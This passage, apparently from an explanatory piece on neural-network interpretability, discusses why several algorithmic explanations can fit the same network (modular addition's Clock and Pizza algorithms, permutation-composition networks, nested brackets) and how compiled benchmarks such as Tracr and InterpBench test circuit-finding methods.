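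Interchange interventions cannot distinguish the counting explanation from the OR explanation if we read any output of at least 0.5 as a 1. For example, if we copy A from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1), the output becomes 2, which we read as the 1 that both explanations predict. The explanations also agree for every other interchange of A or B. They are rivals only if we measure the size of the output, which favours counting because the OR explanation gives no reason to expect a 2.

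In 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested whether explanations are unique by training networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started with algorithms and looked for matching parts of the network, several algorithms passed interchange tests on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it. These results didn't depend on unrestricted alignment maps, which can make almost any algorithm fit.

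These were tiny networks on tiny tasks, so the number of competing explanations may be unusual. A richer task gives more opportunities to tell two algorithms apart, but it also has far more candidate algorithms, too many to list.

### Different algorithms for the same task

An explanation that is correct for one network may be wrong for another with the same outputs. Zhong and colleagues showed this in 2023 for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock (9 + 5 = 2).

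Earlier work had found networks that turn each number into an angle and add the angles, using the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Zhong and colleagues called this the Clock algorithm. They found that other networks average the two points on the circle, which they called the Pizza algorithm. To add 2 and 4, the average of the points at 2 and 4 o'clock lies in the direction of 3 o'clock, and doubling that angle gives 6.

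Unlike the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their average is the centre, which has no direction. A network can compensate by using several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently. However, how strongly its output favours the right answer still tends to depend on how far apart the two numbers are, so researchers can use this to identify the algorithm. Small changes to the architecture or the starting weights were enough to change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran several in parallel.

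Researchers have found it harder to settle how networks combine rearrangements of objects. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that these networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues examined similar networks and proposed instead that units detect whether a rearrangement belongs to a particular set, such as all those that move the first object to third place.

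Later that year, Wu and colleagues gave a more complete description that partly unifies the two, and turned it into a compact proof for networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of these networks, but not for the rest, and ran three times faster than checking every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. Here a coverage test helped to choose between explanations that had each seemed convincing.

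Looking at one component at a time makes these mistakes more likely. Wen and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that process nested brackets of several types. They proved that a single layer's attention can be almost random, rather than linking each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, while the network as a whole still does the task. Ordinary training also produced very different solutions. We therefore can't conclude from an untidy attention pattern that a network has failed to learn the rule, or tell from a tidy one how it applies the rule.

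### Claims that survive

Non-uniqueness is a much bigger problem for some claims than for others. A unit with a fixed window has exactly one truth table. In the XOR network, for example, B is 1 on (1, 1) and 0 on the other three inputs, whichever explanation we prefer. Two formulas that give the same table express the same rule, so convenience is the only reason to choose one over the other.

This is why Gray can claim that his transformers compute XOR while leaving open which circuit does it. The same reasoning applies to claims about a unit's window, or about the running maximum that two of the AlgZoo units store. These claims describe a unit's activation on each input, so someone can check them without knowing whether the rest of the network has a unique description.

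The reply doesn't make structure irrelevant. If one network adds perfectly with the Clock algorithm and another with the Pizza algorithm, they give the same answers, but noise or damage would probably affect them differently. A researcher who wants to predict such failures needs a claim about structure. That claim should include a prediction on which the known alternatives disagree, such as whether the network's confidence depends on the distance between the two numbers.

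Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. That seems reasonable for many purposes, as long as researchers don't then call the explanation *the* algorithm.

### Networks with a known algorithm

It is hard to tell whether a method for explaining networks works if nobody knows what the trained network does. One solution is to build networks whose algorithm is known in advance. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One example program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The compiled network marks each x, then uses attention to average the marks. A researcher can run an interpretability method on this network and compare the result with the program.

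Suppose the program uses 10 of a network's 200 connections, and a method returns 12, of which 8 are right. The method's precision is 67% (8 of 12) and its recall is 80% (8 of 10). We couldn't calculate either figure for an ordinary trained network.

Compiled networks are unrealistically tidy, however. Most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own coordinates, so there is no superposition. For InterpBench, a 2024 collection meant to be more realistic, Gupta and colleagues trained each network to follow a known program. During training, they copied activations between runs and penalised the network unless its output changed as the program's would. They also penalised it if parts outside the intended circuit affected the output. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary networks, and the researchers used the networks to compare several methods for finding circuits.

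These benchmarks are most informative when a method fails. If a method can't find a known circuit in a small network that does little else, there is little reason to trust it on a language model. Success is weaker evidence, because benchmark networks are built to contain a clean circuit, while an ordinary network may have several overlapping circuits or none that a short program describes. InterpBench also uses interchange interventions to put the algorithm into its networks, so they are likely to suit methods based on the same interventions.

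A network can have more than one correct reading even when the intended algorithm is known. If someone built the XOR network to compute "OR but not AND", a method that described its units as counting active inputs would be marked wrong, even though the description is correct.

ARC's hand-built networks could serve as an intermediate test for the 432-weight problem. The 22-unit version does the same task, and its units have known roles. A method that can't estimate this version's 99% accuracy from its weights is unlikely to estimate the 95.3% accuracy of the trained network, where most units still have no known role.
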